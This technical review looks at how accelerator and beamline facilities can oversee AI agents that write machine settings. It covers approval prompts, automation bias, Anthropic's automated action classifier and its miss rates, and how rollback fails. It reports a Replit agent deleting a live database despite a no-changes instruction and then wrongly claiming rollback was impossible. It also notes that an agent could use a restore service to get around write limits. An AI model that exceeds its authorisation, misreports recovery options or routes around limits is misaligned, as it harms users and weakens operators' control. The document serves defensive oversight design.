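Students with a few hours of practice may not represent experienced operators well. Medicine provides evidence about people with years of training, and experience does seem to help there. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of artificial intelligence in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

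When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. In these cases, the very experienced group rated mammograms correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced group, but still got over half of them wrong.

Pathologists in a more recent experiment seem at first to have done much better. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task, this time with a working AI system's estimates to refer to. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

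Rosbach and colleagues found that in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one that matched the system's, an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. In 29 other cases, the system's correct answer led an expert to fix a mistake. Although the advice introduced more errors than it corrected at the threshold, the average estimate moved closer to the truth with AI.

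The 7 per cent figure cannot be compared with the 43 per cent of students who followed a wrong diagnosis, because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including the many for which the system's advice was right. If the system had been wrong in 140 cases where the expert was originally right (an invented number), the same 38 errors would mean that experts followed wrong advice in 27 per cent of those cases. Stein reports similar rates of 6 to 11 per cent from other clinical studies, and the same limit applies to any calculated this way.

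Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate the same image twice rarely give exactly the same number, and a small shift near 25 per cent can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned a correct answer, with 19 cases in each condition, but the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. An operator recovering a lost beam might likewise approve wrong settings no more often than usual but accept larger mistakes.

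In a randomised study of clinicians that Stein summarises, explanations did little to protect against biased AI advice. Accurate advice raised the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Biased advice with an explanation still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased advice alone. A sentence explaining the purpose of a write in an approval prompt may therefore do little to help an operator notice that the write is wrong.

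Language models can mislead doctors as well. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that the models' suggestions helped less-experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased answers removed much of the benefit, and further reasoning from the model did not restore it. This was not a randomised trial, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the clinician study.

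### Which mistakes people notice

Whether a reviewer catches a mistake may depend as much on the kind of mistake as on the reviewer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" The format is very close to that of a prompt to approve writing 1.7 A to a named channel.

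Participants caught 82 per cent of errors that resembled typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits. They caught about 77 per cent of errors where the figure came from the wrong table cell. When they had to apply a rule about which figures counted, they caught only 31 per cent of errors, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

At a facility, a misplaced decimal point resembles the typing errors in Beck and colleagues' study, and a write to the wrong magnet resembles a figure from the wrong cell. A setting that is acceptable during machine studies but not while users are taking data resembles the errors that required a rule to detect. Operators would probably catch fewer errors than the study's participants did, because the participants had the correct figure on the same screen as the wrong one, while Osprey's short prompt gives only the new value and the channel name.

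The errors were also far more common than anyone would tolerate in a control system. Four of the last seven figures were wrong, so a suspicious participant was usually right. People who see one wrong proposal in a hundred have much less reason to stay suspicious, which may be one reason the annotators did so much better than Anthropic's testers.

Beck and colleagues also required some participants to type the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The drop in rejections suggests that people reject less often when doing so means extra work. A bonus for the most accurate 10 per cent had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small or the participants were already trying hard.

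It also made little difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. In the simulator, by contrast, seeing one failure sharply cut later errors. An early mistake may make people more careful only if they discover it. A wrong repair in the simulator left the alarm on, so the student found out that the aid had failed, whereas an annotator who accepted a wrong figure moved on to the next table without learning it was wrong.

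Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues surveyed attitudes a week before the task, so the task could not have shaped the answers. But fewer than half the participants took the survey, and people who distrust AI may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

People also tend to check less when checking is harder. Manzey and colleagues found that students completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary checks when a diagnosis was simple to verify and 91.1 per cent when it was most complex. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to confirm.

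### What carries over to trained operators

None of these experiments took place at an accelerator, a beamline, a telescope or a fusion device. Operators of such machines should be more careful than the participants because they know the equipment, they answer to colleagues whose beam time they could waste, and many have seen control software fail. Judging by the radiologists and by the students who had seen the aid fail, these differences could reduce errors considerably.

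Independent instruments are a weaker protection than they seem. The students in the simulator and the participants in the cockpit task had them, and many still followed the machine. Instruments also help less with checking a write than with checking a diagnosis. A student could compare a diagnosis with the present state of a valve, but no gauge can show the effect of a magnet setting that the agent has not yet sent. Before approving, the operator can check the present current and the archive, but the beam monitors will show whether the setting was good only after the magnet has changed.

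A second person in the control room may not solve the problem either. Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag.

Earlier safeguards also affect which mistakes reach the operator. Value and step limits stop many of the crude numerical errors, which Beck's participants caught most often. The remaining mistakes include plausible values sent to the wrong magnet and permitted changes made at the wrong time. Operators may therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes that reach them than they would without the limits. Consistent with this, the testers added little to the automated reviewer, refusing only about 5 per cent of the commands it had let through.

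The choice of error rate greatly changes how many wrong writes we should expect operators to approve. If an agent proposed 1,000 writes a year and ten were wrong, operators who behaved like Anthropic's testers would approve about nine of the ten. Operators who behaved like the 42 students with an aid would approve about four, and those who behaved like the students who had already seen a failure would approve fewer than one on average.

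Anthropic's figure is probably too pessimistic for a control room where operators confirm a few writes an hour on equipment they know. The 4.5 per cent figure is probably too optimistic, because it comes from two errors among 44 students who had encountered a failure less than two and a half hours earlier. Until a facility has planted its own errors and counted the results, it would be prudent to assume that operators will approve about half of the wrong writes that reach them. That rate is close to the results for the students with an aid and for the very experienced radiologists. At that rate, a facility should not rely on a confirmation prompt as the only protection against a write that could damage equipment.

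## Ways to make people check before they approve

If operators approve about half of the wrong writes that reach them, a facility can try to make the operators more attentive or add a second check. Both take time, and the experimental evidence is much stronger for some remedies than for others.

### Fewer prompts

The simplest remedy is to stop asking people to approve actions that cannot change the machine. An agent tracing a faulty beam monitor may read hundreds of archived values before it proposes one correction. If every read needs approval, the operator has to answer hundreds of harmless prompts before reaching the one that matters. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated reviewer, skips even that review for a fixed list of tools that only read or search.

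An agent that can read without approval is still exposed to planted instructions. In auto mode, a separate program scans the text that tools return and adds a warning if it looks like an attempt to take over the agent. A facility also has to make sure that its tools for reading don't change anything, since a tool for reading a detector may open the shutter first.

Approving a whole plan at once also reduces the number of prompts, and Claude Code users object to plans far more often than to single actions. The remaining prompts still have to help the operator spot a mistake.

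### What the prompt should show

A fuller prompt than Osprey's might contain the following lines for the corrector in sector 3. The channel and currents come from Osprey's example, and the other details are invented.

| Line | What the operator sees | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Horizontal corrector, sector 3 (SR03C:COR:H1:CURRENT) | Channel database |
| Change | From 1.2 A to 1.7 A, a step of 0.5 A | Live reading and the pending write |
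| Limits | −10 to +10 A, largest step 0.5 A | Limits database |
| Machine | Beam on, 38 beamlines taking data | Status channels |
| Expected effect | Beam moves 0.1 mm at the next monitor | Past measurements of this magnet's effect |

None of these lines comes from the language model. If an agent confused sector 3 with sector 8, its explanation would probably fit the mistake, but the channel database would still give the true location.

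The layout also affects how easily an operator can check a write. *AI Watchdog* (2026), in a short review of earlier research, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. An operator can compare 1.2 A with 1.7 A at a glance if the prompt shows both.

The "Machine" line addresses errors that people can catch only by applying a rule. Beck's participants missed most of these, even with the rule on the screen. Software should therefore apply the rule and show the result, such as "user beam is on". If the rule has no exceptions, the software can skip the prompt and refuse any write that breaks it.

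A more detailed approval prompt takes longer to read, and staff must keep a description of every writable device up to date. The expected effect it shows will also be wrong if the machine has changed since the last measurement. A general warning that the AI can make mistakes takes much less work, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Such warnings reduced people's errors in two of the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, but in the third, people who had read the warning still followed wrong suggestions while the AI was assisting them.

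### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

Cognitive forcing designs make a person think about a decision before accepting a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

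When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of answers that followed it from 64 to 48 per cent and raised the share of correct answers from 8 to 27 per cent. These effects were 0.36 and 0.66 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. People who worked without the AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right, so forcing undid only part of the harm. The three designs did not differ significantly.

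Over all questions, forcing made no significant difference. Participants got 57 per cent correct with it and 56 per cent without it. Since forced participants did better when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that they did slightly worse when it was right, at roughly 67 per cent compared with 72. A facility's agent should be right far more than 75 per cent of the time, so any such loss would occur much more often than the gain. Forcing can still be worthwhile if refusing a good write causes a minute's delay and accepting a bad one shuts off the beam.

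Participants rated the forced designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). Those who enjoy demanding thought benefited most, yet they trusted and liked the forced designs less. Many accelerator physicists presumably belong to this group, so the method may be both useful and unpopular in a control room.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) gives more recent and stronger support for having people decide before they see the AI's advice. Yan gave trainee teachers 12 classroom problems, six of them with misleading AI advice. Those who recorded their own answer first copied the misleading advice in full 25.8 per cent of the time, compared with 46.8 per cent for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the two groups were right about equally often (65.2 and 66.2 per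 cent), although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy from deciding first.

However, people may abandon a correct first answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge criminal cases from witness statements. In the case where the AI's verdict was wrong, 66.2 per cent of those who judged first were correct before they saw the verdict, but only 43.2 per cent were correct after they saw it and had to confirm or change their answer. That was not significantly better than the 34.2 per cent among people who saw the AI's verdict first.

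A control system can avoid this relapse by automatically comparing the operator's intended change with the agent's proposal. The operator selects the corrector magnet from a list and enters a current of 1.7 A before seeing the proposal. If the agent proposes 1.7 A for sector 8 but the operator selected a magnet in another sector, the software holds the write. The operator doesn't have to notice the mismatch, and must deliberately change the original entry to accept the agent's proposal.

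Asking the operator to state the expected value works only when the operator can predict it. In an adaptive scan or an unfamiliar fault, the operator doesn't know the answer, which is why the agent is useful. The operator could instead state a direction or a range, but this would catch fewer errors.

There is weaker evidence for making people answer questions about a plan before they approve it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with a planted error. People who had to identify a plan's assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who had to consider "what if" a step changed, but neither group differed clearly from people who answered no questions. After adjustment for personal traits, the assumption questions appeared to lower accuracy,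 which contradicts the raw figures. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a facility shouldn't choose questions by how helpful people find them.

Most of these participants were novices with little at stake. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's advice either before or after making their own decision. Those who decided first rated the advice as less useful. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations among 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric patients.

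### A second person

The benefit of two-person approval depends on the two people failing independently, which is hard to achieve. If each person misses half of the wrong writes and they fail independently, both will miss only a quarter. But each may assume that the other has checked. If that assumption raised each person's miss rate to 70 per cent (an invented figure), the pair would miss 49 per cent, so the second person would add almost no protection. Two people reading the same misleading prompt are also likely to make the same mistake.

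The second person should do a different job from the first. One operator could approve the proposed write while the other, who has seen only the original request, selects the magnet and enters the expected value. Neither should see the other's answer until both have finished. This takes two qualified people a few minutes, so it suits the small number of writes that could damage equipment.

### Planted tests

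A facility can measure operators' attention as Anthropic did with its testers, by occasionally showing them a wrong proposal that the software will never send. At an accelerator, the software might propose a plausible current for a corrector in the wrong sector. If the operator approves it, the software explains the mistake at once, because mistakes seem to make people more careful only when they find out about them.

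Counting operators' edits is a poor substitute for planted tests. *Putting a human in the loop* describes an experiment in which people could accept a pre-filled recommendation but changed it 63 per cent of the time, and their changes made the results less accurate. A log full of edited setpoints would likewise show that operators had made changes, but not that they had checked anything.

Estimating how often an operator misses wrong proposals takes many tests. An operator who catches all 20 wrong proposals in 20 tests could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Pooling results across a crew provides data faster but can hide one inattentive person. Tests also use up time and goodwill, and frequent tests would make wrong proposals seem more common than they are, which might make operators more careful only temporarily. Staff should suspend the tests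 during fault recovery.

### An automated reviewer

Software can also do part of the reviewing. In Anthropic's auto mode, a language model called a classifier checks tool calls before they run. File reads and edits within the user's project are exempt. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, so it would also check a change to a magnet setting sent through a tool server.

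The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it reviews the same material in the second stage, where it can reason at length before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed. Anthropic's March 2026 results show what each stage contributes.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
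|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. This is probably a good trade-off for a programmer whose agent makes thousands of calls. A control room with 20 writes per shift could reasonably accept more false alarms to let fewer dangerous actions through. With a false-alarm rate of 8.5 per cent, the cautious first stage would hold fewer than two good writes per shift, and an operator could check those by hand.

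The 17 per cent figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. "Fix the orbit" could cause the same problem at an accelerator, since it doesn't specify which magnets the agent may change.

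The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to allow a bad action, for instance by stating that the user approved it earlier. It also removes tool results, since they could contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on the overreaching actions.

Explanations can also make reviewers reject correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked restaurant recommendations, with or without an account of how another model had supposedly verified them. The reviewers caught almost every planted error whatever the account claimed, probably because the contrary evidence was always in front of them. But longer accounts made some of them reject more correct recommendations. The worst-affected model's false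 rejection rate rose from 58 to 96 per cent, while the rates for the two most advanced models hardly changed.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that attacked it with artificial examples. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. But Anthropic said in March that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised people to review such changes themselves. That advice applies to an accelerator serving 40 beamlines. Since careful review is rarer than Anthropic assumes, it is sensible to use both, with the classifier screening a write before the operator sees it.

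### What the reviewer does not know about the machine

A classifier that never receives tool results has no reading of the machine's state. In the sector 3 example, it would receive a request to raise the current by 0.5 A and a write of 1.7 A, but not the 1.2 A reading that connects them, so it could not determine whether the step was 0.5 A or 3 A. Anthropic had a similar problem with commands that discard unsaved work, and now gives the classifier the project's current status before such a command. A facility could have ordinary software supply a few live readings as numbers, leaving no free text where instructions could be hidden.

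The classifier's standard rules also cover software problems such as deleted files, stolen passwords and leaked data. A facility can add rules about magnets and shutters, but a language model applying them would only be estimating how the beam will respond. Limits checks and simulation are better suited to that.

Reviewers should be especially suspicious of reassuring information. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in code, using notes from an analysis program that were sometimes false. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, but false notes that a check was missing did no significant harm, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step improved one model's accuracy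 by 12 points and another's by a smaller, uncertain amount. If an agent's request includes the statement "shutter closed", software should therefore read the shutter's channel before any reviewer relies on the statement.

The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Osprey's reference agent is Claude Code, and the March classifier ran on a Claude model. Hiding the agent's explanation prevents persuasion, but it won't help if both models misread the same channel name. Using a reviewer from another company might help, although Liu and Gao found the same susceptibility to false reassurance in models from four companies. A numerical limit would not share these mistakes because it does not depend on a language model.

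### Night shifts, visiting users and unattended scans

At night, a control room may have one tired operator and only a few writes to approve. The full prompt and the typed expected value work well here because the operator knows the magnets and has time to consider each write. Even during a recovery, ten writes with a 30-second delay before each would add only five minutes to an outage of half an hour or more. Writes that need a second person can wait until morning or justify a phone call.

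A visiting beamline user can't predict a motor position but knows the sample well enough to choose which area to scan. Before the agent proposes a scan, the software could ask the user to draw a box around that area on an image of the sample. It would then plot the agent's coordinates on the same image and hold the scan if the two areas did not match.

Nobody answers prompts during an unattended scan, so people have to check the plan before they leave. A second scientist can review the region, the limits and the maximum number of points once, which is far easier than having someone answer every prompt overnight. The automated reviewer then checks anything the agent does outside the approved plan. Auto mode hands control to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the agent's program if nobody is available. At a beamline, separate software would also have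 to stop the motors and close the shutter, because a scan already in the Queue Server can continue after the agent's program has ended.

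## What can be undone and what cannot

Careful checking takes time, so a facility will want to save it for the actions that matter most. An obvious way to choose them is by whether they can be undone.

An action is reversible if someone can quickly return the equipment to its earlier physical condition and nobody loses anything of value in the meantime. Moving a stage 2 mm through open space is usually reversible. An action is recoverable with losses if staff can restore a working condition only by using up hours, materials or beam time. An irreversible action destroys something that no later command can bring back.

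Whether an event can be undone sometimes depends on who is affected. When the ALS loses its beam, staff can refill the ring, so most users lose only time. But a user who was halfway through recording a chemical reaction in their only sample cannot repeat the measurement.

Sending the old setpoint again often does little to reverse the effects of a change. Some accelerators have superconducting magnets, whose coils carry large currents without resistance as long as they stay very cold. If part of a coil gets too warm, its resistance returns and the current heats it further, which is called a quench. Protection circuits must then remove the magnet's stored energy before it damages the coil. The magnet can't carry its old current again until the coil has cooled, which can take hours.

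An ion trap can lose its contents even faster. Radio-frequency voltages hold the ions in place, and a single command could switch them off. Wang and colleagues give this as an example of an action that needs a person's approval. Another command would turn the voltages back on, but the trap would be empty. The agent at Duke could not refill it because the oven and the gas doser are both off limits to it, so a person would have to.

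X-rays can damage a sample permanently by breaking its chemical bonds. Closing the shutter stops further damage but doesn't repair what has already happened.

### The same current, a different field

A change that looks reversible may not be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent mistakenly raises the current in a bending magnet from 100 A to 120 A. If an operator sets it back to 100 A, that may not fully undo the change.

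| Moment | Current reported | Magnetic field |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake, after a rise from zero | 100 A | 0.5000 tesla |
| During the mistake | 120 A | 0.6000 tesla |
| After the operator restores the setpoint | 100 A | 0.5010 tesla |

The current is back at 100 A, but the field is 0.2 per cent too strong. If the magnet bends the beam by 10 degrees, the extra bend is about 0.35 thousandths of a radian, which puts the beam 3.5 mm off course ten metres downstream. The control system shows nothing wrong, because the setpoint and the readback are both 100 A.

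The cause is hysteresis. The iron in a magnet keeps some magnetism from earlier currents, so the magnet's field depends on those currents as well as the present one. SLAC (2022), the accelerator laboratory in California, compares this to the hot water left in the pipes after someone turns off the hot tap. Ryan Roussel, a scientist there, says that staff who don't know a magnet's history well will find it hard to choose settings that produce a specific beam. The effect isn't always large enough to matter. The ALS measurement of insertion devices, for example, showed no significant hysteresis in the beam size.

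*Magnetic Hysteresis and TRIUMF's Fancy Set Function* (Nasser, 2022) measured hysteresis in a bending magnet at TRIUMF, Canada's particle accelerator centre. Nasser raised the current from zero to 500 A in steps of 10 A, then lowered it again, recording the field at each step. At the same current, the field was higher on the way down than on the way up.

To remove the dependence on history, an operator can cycle the magnet. TRIUMF's method swings the current above and below the desired value in ever smaller swings until the field settles. Each swing is smaller than the last by the same factor *k*, and for *N* full periods the factor follows from

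first swing × *k*^(2*N*) = last swing.

Suppose the example magnet's supply runs from 0 to 200 A. TRIUMF uses the largest first swing that the supply allows, here 100 A. With five periods and a last swing of 1 A, *k* is about 0.63, so the swings shrink from 100 A to 63, 40, 25 and so on down to 1 A. The operator has to sweep the current across the supply's whole range to undo an error of 20 A. That is impossible while the magnet is steering a beam that people are using, and an agent limited to steps of 0.5 A could do it only very slowly, if at all.

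In Nasser's tests, a last swing of 1 or 2 A left the field near the middle of the range between the rising and falling values, but one of 10 A did not. More periods gave more consistent results but took much longer. The method works less well near the ends of the power supply's range, where there is less room to swing the current.

Cycling brings the magnet to a reproducible field, but not necessarily the one it had before the mistake. In the example, the current had first reached 100 A by rising from zero, so the field was on the low side. After cycling, it would be between 0.5000 and 0.5010 tesla. Cycling restores the original field only if staff had also cycled the magnet when they first set it.

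The operator could instead watch the beam and lower the current until the beam returns to its old path, at about 99.8 A in this example. The setpoint would then no longer match the saved 100 A, and anyone who later restored the saved value would move the beam off that path again.

Larger laboratories have planned to use both cycling and prediction. Wolf (2007) proposed that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, should begin with a long cycle that brings the magnets to a known state regardless of their history. Later, a model of the magnets would predict the corrections and shorten the cycle. Lu, Kain and colleagues (2024) report in *Hysteresis Modeling and Compensation* that uncorrected effects of magnetic history still make CERN's Super Proton Synchrotron less efficient and less flexible to operate, and they are using machine learning to compensate.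 SLAC has a model for the same purpose. If such a model predicts the field after the agent's mistake, the software could offer the operator a corrected current instead of the old one.

### How a control system returns to old settings

For an accelerator, rollback nearly always means restoring recorded settings with a save-and-restore program. Control System Studio, a widely used set of control-room tools, includes one for EPICS, and Hellert and colleagues describe the current version of the toolkit, Phoebus, as the standard interface at the ALS. According to Control System Studio's *Save-And-Restore*, the work goes as follows:

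1. Staff make a list of channels, called a configuration. They can pair each setpoint with its readback and mark channels that the program must never write to.
2. The program reads every channel on the list and stores the values as a snapshot. Staff can tag an especially good one as "golden".
3. Before a restore, the operator opens the snapshot. The program shows the saved values beside the live ones and highlights the differences, and the operator can exclude channels.
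4. The program writes the remaining saved values to the machine.
5. The operator checks which writes failed and whether the devices have reached their old values.

Comparing current settings with a saved snapshot is at least as useful as restoring the snapshot. The Spallation Neutron Source (SNS) in Tennessee built its own program to do both, and Galambos, Patton and Pelaia (2007), in *SCORE*, call the comparison feature especially critical. It shows operators what has changed since the machine last ran well, so they don't have to restore values blindly until performance improves. A typical snapshot had about 1,000 rows. Using the program, operators could bring back well-tuned, high-power beam on their own a few hours after a major power failure.

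Restoring from a snapshot requires one taken before the mistake. Jefferson Lab in Virginia avoids this requirement by restoring from its archive of past channel values. According to *The ReCap User's Guide* (Hoebel, Kessee and Slominski, 2026), an operator can compare channel values from any two moments, or from one moment and the present. This suits mistakes that people discover late, as long as the archive includes the channels the agent changed.

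A restore can appear to succeed without returning every device to its earlier state. Control System Studio's *Save-and-restore service*, the guide to the program's central server, states that an empty list of failures means every channel was restored correctly, but the list covers only failed writes. Galambos and colleagues warn that a magnet's current may not return to its old value after a restore, especially if its power supply has tripped (switched itself off). A separate comparison of the live readback with the saved setpoint can catch this. The comparison's default tolerance is zero, so a reading of 100.003 A instead of 100 A counts as different. Staff have to choose a tolerance for each kind of device, or the real faults will be hard to find among hundreds of trivial differences.

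Even a perfect match with the snapshot confirms only the recorded numbers. *Phoebus Save and Restore Service* (Weiss, 2024) describes a restore as returning the system to its state when the snapshot was taken. This is true of the settings, but the magnet in the example would pass the comparison even if its field were still wrong.

### How a restore fails

The simplest way a restore can fail is that the snapshot has no value for a setting. At the SNS, if a device was unplugged when someone took the snapshot, the program stores no number for it and skips it during the restore. Fermilab's *save restore* describes a save of the whole complex that can leave out certain properties by design. In Control System Studio, changing a configuration doesn't update the snapshots already made from it, so a magnet added in June is absent from a snapshot made in May. If the agent then sets that magnet incorrectly,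 restoring the May snapshot won't correct it.

A facility can close much of this gap by generating the snapshot configuration from the agent's whitelist, so that the snapshot includes every channel the agent may write to. The writing tool should also record each channel's old value just before changing it.

That record has to contain the channel's real name. Suppose that, in the Lightfall session where the agent confused "LL Z" with LS_LLHTA, the scientist had moved the wrong axis by 2 mm and then tried to undo the move by hand. Moving the true LL Z back by 2 mm would have left both axes out of place. Software that had recorded the channel it actually wrote to would have moved LS_LLHTA back.

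A snapshot can also mix values from different moments. Fermilab's full save takes about 15 minutes, even with 20 front-end computers working in parallel. If an agent changes ten magnets during that time, the save may contain the old values of some and the new values of others, a combination that never existed on the machine.

Hardware changes can also make snapshots invalid. If a technician resets a motor's zero point after a repair, a saved position of 12.5 mm refers to a different place. The comparison will show saved and live positions as equal when they are physically different, and a restore could drive the stage into something. Staff should record repairs and recalibrations alongside the snapshots and retire any snapshots that no longer apply.

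Order matters when one device protects another. Suppose a snapshot records the shutter open and an absorber in front of the detector, but now the shutter is closed and the absorber is out. When Control System Studio restores the snapshot, it writes all the channels in parallel, in no defined order. The shutter opens in a fraction of a second, but the absorber may need ten seconds to arrive, so the full beam hits the detector until it does. To prevent this, the software has to move the absorber first and wait until the readback shows that it has arrived before opening the shutter. A prewritten procedure can do this, or staff can split the snapshot into stages and check each one before starting the next.

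A restore can also be incomplete. If six magnets together form a bump in the beam's path and only five return to their old values, the beam may be worse than before the restore. Control System Studio continues when a write fails and lists the failures at the end. Jefferson Lab's program attempts a full restore first and prompts the operator before doing a partial one.

Restoring saved settings can also undo other people's work. Suppose an agent changes one magnet at 10:00, and by 10:20 a colleague has tuned six others to improve the beam. Restoring the 09:59 snapshot to undo the agent's mistake would also erase the colleague's improvements. *Restore*, SLAC's guide to its own restore tool, advises operators to tell their colleagues first and, when unsure, to start with a few channels.

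Software can help by restoring only the channels the agent changed, and only if they still have the values the agent gave them. If the agent set a magnet to 1.7 A and it now reads 1.6 A, somebody has adjusted it since, and a person should decide what to do. Du and colleagues also recommend a common lock for the agent, operator screens and scripts, so that only one of them can command a piece of equipment at a time. The lock would prevent anyone from retuning the magnets during the restore.

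Restarting a controller does not reliably roll back an agent's change. EPICS has a module called autosave, which saves chosen values while a controller runs and writes them back when it starts. If autosave has already stored the agent's wrong value, a restart will restore it.

### When the agent does the restoring

When an agent restores earlier settings to correct its own mistake, the restore is a large write and needs at least the same safeguards as the original one. Control System Studio's server accepts restore requests from other programs, and a program can supply its own list of channels and values. An agent with access to that function could use it as a general tool for writing settings, not just for restoring them. Because the writes would come from the server, limits in the agent's own connector or gateway might not apply to them.

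The server's guide describes roles that restrict what each user may do, but a setting that is on by default lets any logged-in user bypass them. A facility should check that setting and give the agent a tool that can restore only what the agent has changed.

Lost replies can also cause errors when an agent undoes a change. If the agent moves a stage by 2 mm and then undoes the move twice because the reply to the first undo was lost, the stage ends up 2 mm on the other side of its starting point. Du and colleagues advise an agent to check with the service that carries out the commands before resending one, and not to treat an operation as cancelled until that service confirms the cancellation.

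### Interface changes that revert cleanly

Lightfall's agent also writes software, and rollback works much better there. When the agent creates or edits an operator panel, Lightfall records the change in git, a version-control system that keeps every earlier version of each file. Pandolfi and colleagues point out that staff can reverse any such change with git's revert command. Other users receive a new panel only after staff have reviewed it.

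Git can undo a change to the panel's code because the files fully define that code. The text has no physical state, such as temperature, wear or residual magnetism, that git would fail to restore. If a colleague has since edited the same lines, git reports a conflict, whereas restoring setpoints would silently overwrite the colleague's work.

Reverting a panel doesn't undo everything connected with it. During the May 2026 session, the scientist asked the agent to install OpenCV, an image-processing library, because one camera needed it. The library went into Lightfall's software environment, so reverting the panel's file would not remove it. If someone had used the panel to move the wrong motor, reverting the panel would correct the button but leave the motor where it was.

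### Damage that no restore could repair

Two accidents show how a wrong value can do lasting damage. No language model was involved in either.

The first accident happened at CERN on 25 October 2004, during tests of the line that carries protons from the SPS towards the LHC. According to CERN's accident report, the power supply of an extraction magnet switched off moments before the beam left the ring. The current was already falling, so the magnet bent the beam by the wrong amount. About 34 trillion protons struck the wall of the beam pipe inside another magnet and cut a gash roughly 25 cm long. CERN had to replace the damaged magnet.

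Nobody had typed a wrong number, and the extraction magnet's setpoint may well have been correct throughout. But a bad setpoint could cause the same damage, because the beam responds only to the magnet's actual current. The event was over before an operator could have read a warning, so only an automatic system could have prevented it.

The second accident destroyed Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray astronomy satellite, in March 2016. According to the investigation by JAXA, the Japanese space agency, the control system wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating and made it rotate by correcting for this. The satellite then switched to an emergency mode and fired its thrusters to stop the rotation. But staff had sent it incorrect thruster settings about four weeks earlier, so the thrusters made it spin faster until parts broke off, including its solar panels. In late April, JAXA stopped trying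 to recover the satellite.

During those four weeks, staff could have fully reversed the mistake by sending up the right settings, and it did no harm until the satellite needed them. They didn't correct it because nobody knew the settings were wrong. JAXA found that staff had not properly checked them before use.

A coding agent caused a third, less serious loss. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of a project run by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission. By his account, the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly and said that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

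Lemkin got his data back, but during the emergency he had no reliable way of knowing whether he would. Nobody had tested the rollback on his project beforehand, and the agent wrongly told him it would not work. It could just as easily have promised a backup that did not exist. Facilities should therefore use scheduled machine studies to practise restoring the settings the agent is allowed to change, and measure how long it takes to get the beam back.

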